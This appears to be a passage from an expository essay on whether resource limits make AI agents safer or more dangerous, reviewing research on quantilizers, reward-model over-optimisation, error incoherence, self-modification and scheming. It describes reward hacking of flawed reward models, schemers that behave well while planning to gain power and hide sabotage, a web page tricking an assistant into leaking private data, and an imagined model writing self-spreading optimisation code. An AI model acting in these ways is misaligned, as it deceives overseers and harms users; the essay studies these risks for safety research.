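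Zhang, Li and colleagues show that the best policy under such a limit follows the free-energy rule, with the reference model as the default and 1/β as the penalty per nat (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026).

The penalty for departing from the default policy helps with ordinary reward models, which can overrate unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training with these models gave much better results with the penalty than without it. With a reward model designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, the penalty made the results worse because it also excluded good answers.

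### An average is weaker than a cap

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single outcome can become than it was under the default policy. Relative entropy averages the logarithm of that increase over everything the agent does, so it barely changes when an outcome becomes many times more likely but stays rare.

Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one outcome a false score of one million, and its default probability is 10^-12. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds 1,000 to the expected score. The relative entropy is about

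$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the probability to at most 10^-10, which would add 0.0001 to the expected score.

An agent that follows the free-energy rule would choose the mis-scored outcome far more often than once in 1,000 times. Choosing it every time takes only 27.6 nats and adds a million points. If ordinary scores are small by comparison, the agent will choose it more than half the time unless each nat subtracts at least 36,000 points. Even producing the outcome once in 1,000 times, which takes only 0.02 nats, can do serious harm. If the outcome is merely a useless answer, the harm is small, but if it is a disaster that should have scored minus one million, the true expected value falls by 1,000.

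Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed scores. Scores are heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. If the default policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target average score, some policy reaches it while keeping its relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

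One such policy raises the probability of scores above *t* to *c/t*. This adds roughly *c* or more to the average, and the relative entropy is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the relative entropy shrinks towards zero as *t* increases. The table shows the relative entropy from adding at least about 1,000 points to the average for one heavy tail and one light tail.

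| Threshold *t* | New probability of a score above *t* | Cost if P(score > t) = t^-3 | Cost if P(score > t) = e^-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.1 | 2.4 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 10^6 | 0.001 | 0.03 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 10^9 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 nats | 1,000 nats |

If the true value of outcomes is light-tailed and only the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no relative entropy from the default is worth about the same as the default, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that such high-scoring policies exist, but training may not find them. They think an agent under an ordinary penalty would more likely move far from the default, and its true value might then rise too.

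With light tails, a small relative entropy allows only a small rise in the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true value, and that value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

Whether a reward model's errors are independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Suppose the model makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the model overrates, so an agent that accepts only extremely high scores gets answers of average quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors do depend on quality, and use this to explain why an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation lowered true performance, even though reward models' errors seem to have light tails.

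### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

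They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's usual level, and the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points but add 13 nats of divergence from the chat model, which is very little gain for so much divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings and could have missed better ones.

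Zhang and colleagues likewise report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With the usual penalty, the training score kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to find strings of tokens that the reward model scored too highly, so such attacks can produce heavy tails even when ordinary text does not.

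Their remedy is to replace relative entropy with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln\sum_a d(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{d(a)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes relative entropy. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which the agent raises any outcome's probability above the default, and a quantilizer limits this same factor. In the example of the outcome with the false score of one million, the divergence is 0.02 nats at α = 1, 13.8 at α = 2 and 20.7 in the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed score distributions, capping Rényi divergence with α above 1 also caps the rise in the average score.

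In their experiments, the score from the stronger reward model mostly levelled off under a Rényi penalty instead of collapsing. But they gave the Rényi and relative entropy penalties the same weight, and Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than relative entropy, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall. The stronger reward model was also only a stand-in for human judgement.

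Developers already have a simpler method with a firm cap, called best-of-*n* sampling. The reference model generates *n* answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Because the chosen answer must be among the *n*, no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was under the reference model. With *n* = 100, this is the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

### What the limit takes away

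The cap limits rare good actions as well as rare bad ones. If a person would think of a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that uses people as its default will propose it at most once in ten million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not consider limits on the amount of optimisation a worthwhile safety measure, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and would significantly lower its performance. That seems right for tasks that need an idea people rarely have. The loss can be small where good actions are common. In the example with evenly spread scores, the top tenth still averages 95 points out of 100.

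The limit also multiplies any risk the default already carries. If one default action in 100 is disastrous and these actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses a disaster every time. It takes about three million disaster-free observations of the default to show with 95% confidence that its probability of disaster is below one in a million. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted default would come from. A model that imitates people is an obvious candidate, but it may be least accurate about the rare actions that matter most.

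Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is 63%, compared with 1% under a default policy with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per decision. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A harmful plan can also consist of steps that are each fairly ordinary. Suppose it has ten steps, each with a default probability of 1%, so that the default would follow the whole plan with probability 10^-20. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the default, so a quantilizer applied at each step could follow the plan every time. Applying the same limit to the whole plan would keep its probability at or below 10^-18. But a factor of 100 spread evenly over ten steps lets each step become only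 about 1.6 times as likely, which leaves the agent little room to improve on the default.

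## Are agents that trade accuracy for resources more dangerous?

Designers give an agent a quantilizer's limit to make it safer, but most agents face limits simply because time, memory and energy are scarce. The argument that these limits make an agent more dangerous has three steps:

1. Saving resources makes the agent's reasoning harder to explain.
2. When people can't explain an agent's reasoning, they are less able to foresee and correct its mistakes.
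3. If the agent is capable, the mistakes that get through do serious harm.

The first step of the argument holds for some savings, such as replacing written reasoning with hidden loops, but not for others, such as following a few fixed rules. The rest depends on which agent this one is supposed to be more dangerous than.

Suppose a company uses an agent to approve payments, and a reviewer checks the agent's reasoning. Whenever the reviewer misses a mistake, the company loses the whole payment. The company trusts a weaker agent only with small sums.

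| Agent | Mistakes per 1,000 payments | Share the reviewer catches | Size of each payment | Loss per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 10 | 90% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Equally accurate, but saves computation by hiding its reasoning | 10 | 50% | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Weaker, writes out its reasoning | 40 | 90% | €1,000 | €4,000 |

The agent with hidden reasoning is five times as dangerous as the equally accurate one that writes its reasoning out. The weaker agent makes the most mistakes but does the least harm, because the company entrusts it with less. But the reviewer may not need to see the reasoning. If checking each payment against an invoice catches 90% of mistakes, hiding the reasoning makes little difference.

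An ideal agent with the same goal makes no mistakes by the standard of that goal, so if the goal is sound, it is safer than any agent in the table. But if the company told it only to avoid late-payment fees, it would pay every invoice at once, including the forged ones. That rule fully explains its behavior, yet it could lose more money than the other three agents together. An explanation makes an agent safer only if someone uses it to change the goal or stop the agent.

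### Random and systematic errors

An agent that reasons unreliably makes different mistakes each time, rather than repeating the same one as an agent with a bad goal would. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears about superintelligent AI usually assume it will pursue one goal consistently. He argued that people are intelligent, yet their behaviour is often inconsistent and self-defeating. In his survey, one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured only people's opinions.

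Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, in a research programme run by Anthropic. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the random share of the error, calculated as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

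Several versions of this measure gave similar results. In the version that uses squared errors, suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability *p*. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the random share, which is the variance divided by this total, is *p*. The random share is therefore 90% for a model that is right nine times in ten and 10% for one that is right once in ten.

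The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. The random share rose with reasoning length on graduate-level science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for many. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and reveal nothing about the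 models, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

The random share of a model's error rose when the model reasoned for longer on its own, but larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced that share and improved accuracy for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced the random share much more. In a test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging *n* answers divided the variance by *n* and left the bias unchanged. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging four answers lowers the random share from 50% to 20%.

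An agent that saves resources by thinking less or answering only once tends to make more random errors, but using more resources may not remove its systematic errors. Random errors are usually easier to deal with. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each fail on 1% of tasks. If the failures are random, about ten copies fail on any given task, and running the task again usually fixes the problem. If the failures are systematic, all thousand copies fail on the same tasks, and fail on them again when they retry. But retrying doesn't help if an agent has already done something irreversible. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

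### Do larger models make more random errors?

In the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

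*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, the random share of the error fell or stayed the same as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of the five question groups. The critique also points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. A high random share therefore doesn't rule out that such a model could pursue a harmful goal.

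In the two-answer example, a model that leaks a password in one conversation out of ten has a random share of 90%, even if every leak serves the same purpose. The random share measures how consistently a model fails when it repeats a task, but people who worry about hidden goals want to know why it fails.

In a reply written on their behalf, Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They also acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined right answers. They expect systematic error to dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, because making the model more capable removes its other errors but not the error caused by the goal.

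### A budget that ends the task

Some limits change what an agent chooses to do, even if it reasons perfectly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction, which rises or falls with each reply. The user ends the conversation if satisfaction reaches zero. Satisfaction is now 10, and the assistant has one reply left.

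| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average that the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10 and chooses the extremely detailed answer. A manager of a nearly bankrupt company has the same incentive to gamble if someone else must pay the debts.

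With a long conversation ahead, the same budget can make the assistant too cautious. Suppose satisfaction is 20 and 300 replies remain. If the assistant always asks for more detail when satisfaction is 20 or below and gives moderate answers otherwise, it can expect to earn about 2,000 more points without ever losing the user. An extremely detailed answer now would have a 5% chance of losing all those points, an average loss of about 100. The assistant should therefore ask for more detail. This reply earns the fewest immediate points on average, but it raises satisfaction to 21, so a loss of 20 would no longer end the conversation.

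Jarne Ornia and colleagues trace both effects to the two parts of an action's value. The immediate reward encourages risk because losses are cut off at the budget, while the future reward encourages caution because it depends on survival. An agent that ignored its budget would give the moderate answer, so in the one-reply case it would be safer than one that plans around the budget perfectly. The planning agent does harm because it skilfully optimises a score that leaves out part of the user's loss. If the score counted the full loss of 100, the assistant would choose the moderate answer in the final round.

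### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Small errors can also grow if an agent can change its own program. A perfect optimiser has no reason to replace its goals, because a future self with different goals would be worse at achieving its present ones. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify is harmless for such an agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this no longer holds if the agent's choices are slightly imperfect.

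Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At each step, it may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. After *t* steps, the most it can have lost, compared with an agent that did not modify itself, is about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows because the agent discounts distant losses. If γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 that begins 44 steps from now counts as 0.0097 today. An agent with ε = 0.01 can therefore accept a change to its own program that causes this loss. The table shows how large the loss can become for this agent, whose future is worth at most 10.

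| Step | Largest possible loss | Share of all attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss would take more than 900 steps to become total.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge of people's goals, their surroundings or the right discount factor. If an agent's idea of utility is off by at most ε, its loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.2 for ε = 0.01 but 10 for ε = 0.5, so the guarantee is useful only if the error is small. A perfect optimiser with a badly wrong goal can lose everything from the start, and it will also protect that goal from change.

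These are worst cases, because the proof assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody can correct it, and that its errors can always fall where they do the most damage. An agent whose small errors were scattered at random might rarely damage its own goals. The loss is also measured by the agent's original goals, so it harms people only if those goals were good for them. Still, the result shows one situation where a nearly perfect agent can be much more dangerous than a perfect one with the same good goal.

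### Limits that protect

Scarce computation may discourage deception. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers models that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. Such a schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must work out that good behaviour serves its plan and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence and keep its story consistent.

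Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model with 1,000 layers that can take at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, scheming uses at least 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer might need fewer parameters because its goal is simpler, but he estimates that this saves no more than 0.0001% of the total. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal. However, he calls the calculation hazy, and training may not be sensitive enough for either difference to matter. A model with memory could also make the decision once and store it.

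Designers can make scheming harder by limiting a model's time and computing power, requiring it to plan in readable text, and setting better traps for it. Carlsmith warns that these measures may make the model less competitive, and some amount to using a weaker model. Saving resources in other ways can make scheming easier. In the 60-layer transformer described earlier, ten steps are 0.2% of the longest chain of operations the model can carry out between readable tokens. If the model sends its internal state through the same layers four times, that share falls to 0.05%.

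In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose combining deliberately limited agents. Each agent would have a narrow speciality and only the information, tools and permissions it needs. For example, they advise against giving one office assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because a malicious web page could trick it into sending the private data to a stranger. If separate agents do these jobs, the one that reads the page has no private data to leak. Records of the messages between agents also help investigators find which one failed, so they can repair it without rebuilding the whole system.

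The proposal includes no experiments showing that such systems are safer, and Hyland and colleagues discuss several ways it could fail. Groups of simple agents can behave in ways that nobody would predict from the individual agents. Some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to divide. Planning and persuasion serve both good and bad purposes, so designers may be unable to remove the dangerous abilities without losing useful ones. Splitting a task can also add errors. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, then all five are right only about 90% of the time.

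### Strong systems made of weak parts

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger lies in strong optimisation, wherever it comes from. The essay describes a hypothetical language model with no memory, no wishes of its own and about ten seconds' worth of thought per answer. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has it turn each one into code, and runs the code.

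If the user runs this program, some of the calls to the model identify poor coordination in the work and write code to share results, improve the program and spread it to other computers. The system becomes a powerful optimiser, although no single call planned this. The model wrote the program only because it was an effective answer to the user's request, and training had made the model good at finding such answers.

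The paperclip story is fiction, and the essay concedes that the program might simply crash. But limiting each call doesn't limit the total. A thousand ten-second calls add up to almost three hours of computation. In the story, the limit that works is the user's refusal to run the program. Similarly, a system of small specialised agents is as dangerous as a single agent if together they can do the same things with as little supervision. Hyland and colleagues warn that a coordinating agent with access to everything would bring back the risks they want to avoid, and they recommend limiting the coordinator too.

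### Cheap approximations to moral decisions

An agent with limited resources also has to decide how much effort to put into considering other people's interests. Contractualism is the view that people should act according to agreements that everyone affected would accept under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement can take a lot of time and information. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement instead. An agent could follow an established rule in a routine case, imagine how the people affected would bargain in an unusual one, and bring real people together when the case is new and important.

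In their formal version, the agent picks the method *m* that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person *i* gains from it, and *C* is the effort of using the method. Suppose a rule would give two people a gain of 2 each, while imagined bargaining would find an arrangement that gives them 3 each. The products are 4 and 9. If applying the rule takes 0.1 units of effort and bargaining takes 3, the agent should bargain, because 9 − 3 = 6 is more than 4 − 0.1 = 3.9. If bargaining would only lead back to the rule, the agent should use the rule and score 3.9 instead of 1.

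One flaw in the formula is that the method it ranks highest can depend on the unit of measurement. If the agent measures both gains and costs in units twice as large, the rule scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and bargaining scores 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75, so the rule now scores higher. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible way to express their idea.

The researchers tested the idea on four language models with 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one situation, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner it cannot reach. In the easy cases, following the rule and imagining a bargain led to the same decision, while in the hard ones everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models that reasoned from rules used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that imagined a bargain were nearly perfect on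 both but used the most tokens. When asked to choose a method for each case, the models were more accurate than with rules alone and used fewer tokens than with bargaining alone. The benefit seemed largest for o4-mini, the smallest model.

Levine and colleagues wrote the cases, decided the right answers themselves, and included no category of cases in which imagined bargaining leads to the wrong decision. The test therefore leaves out a dangerous kind of mistake, in which an agent concludes that people would consent to something they would actually refuse. An agent that always follows the rule about protected files will sometimes miss a chance to help, but an overseer can easily check whether it obeyed.

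### How much harder is it to align a bounded agent?

Some of the strongest theoretical support for the danger argument comes from *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). It treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they nearly agree, with high probability, about every objective that matters. Let *M* be the number of objectives, *N* the number of people and AI systems, and *D* the number of situations they may need to tell apart. In the worst case, even agents with unlimited computing power need to exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

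$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. Twice as many objectives therefore require at least twice as much communication.

The minimum for unlimited agents grows in proportion to MN²D under more realistic assumptions about how they communicate, where D is the number of situations. For bounded agents that learn about the world from samples, the number of computing steps can grow in proportion to MNe^D if rare situations matter. Going from 10 situations to 20 would then double the minimum for unlimited agents but multiply the minimum for bounded ones by about 22,000. Because a bounded agent can't examine every situation, there may always be rare ones in which it pursues a high score at the expense of what people want.

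By this measure, a bounded agent can be far harder to align than an unlimited one with the same task. But the bound describes the worst case, and real tasks may have regularities that let an agent learn about many situations at once. The same formula also supports giving agents narrower tasks, since each situation a designer removes divides the bounded agent's minimum by about 2.7. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* therefore favours agreeing on a small set of objectives for each use and concentrating tests on the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.
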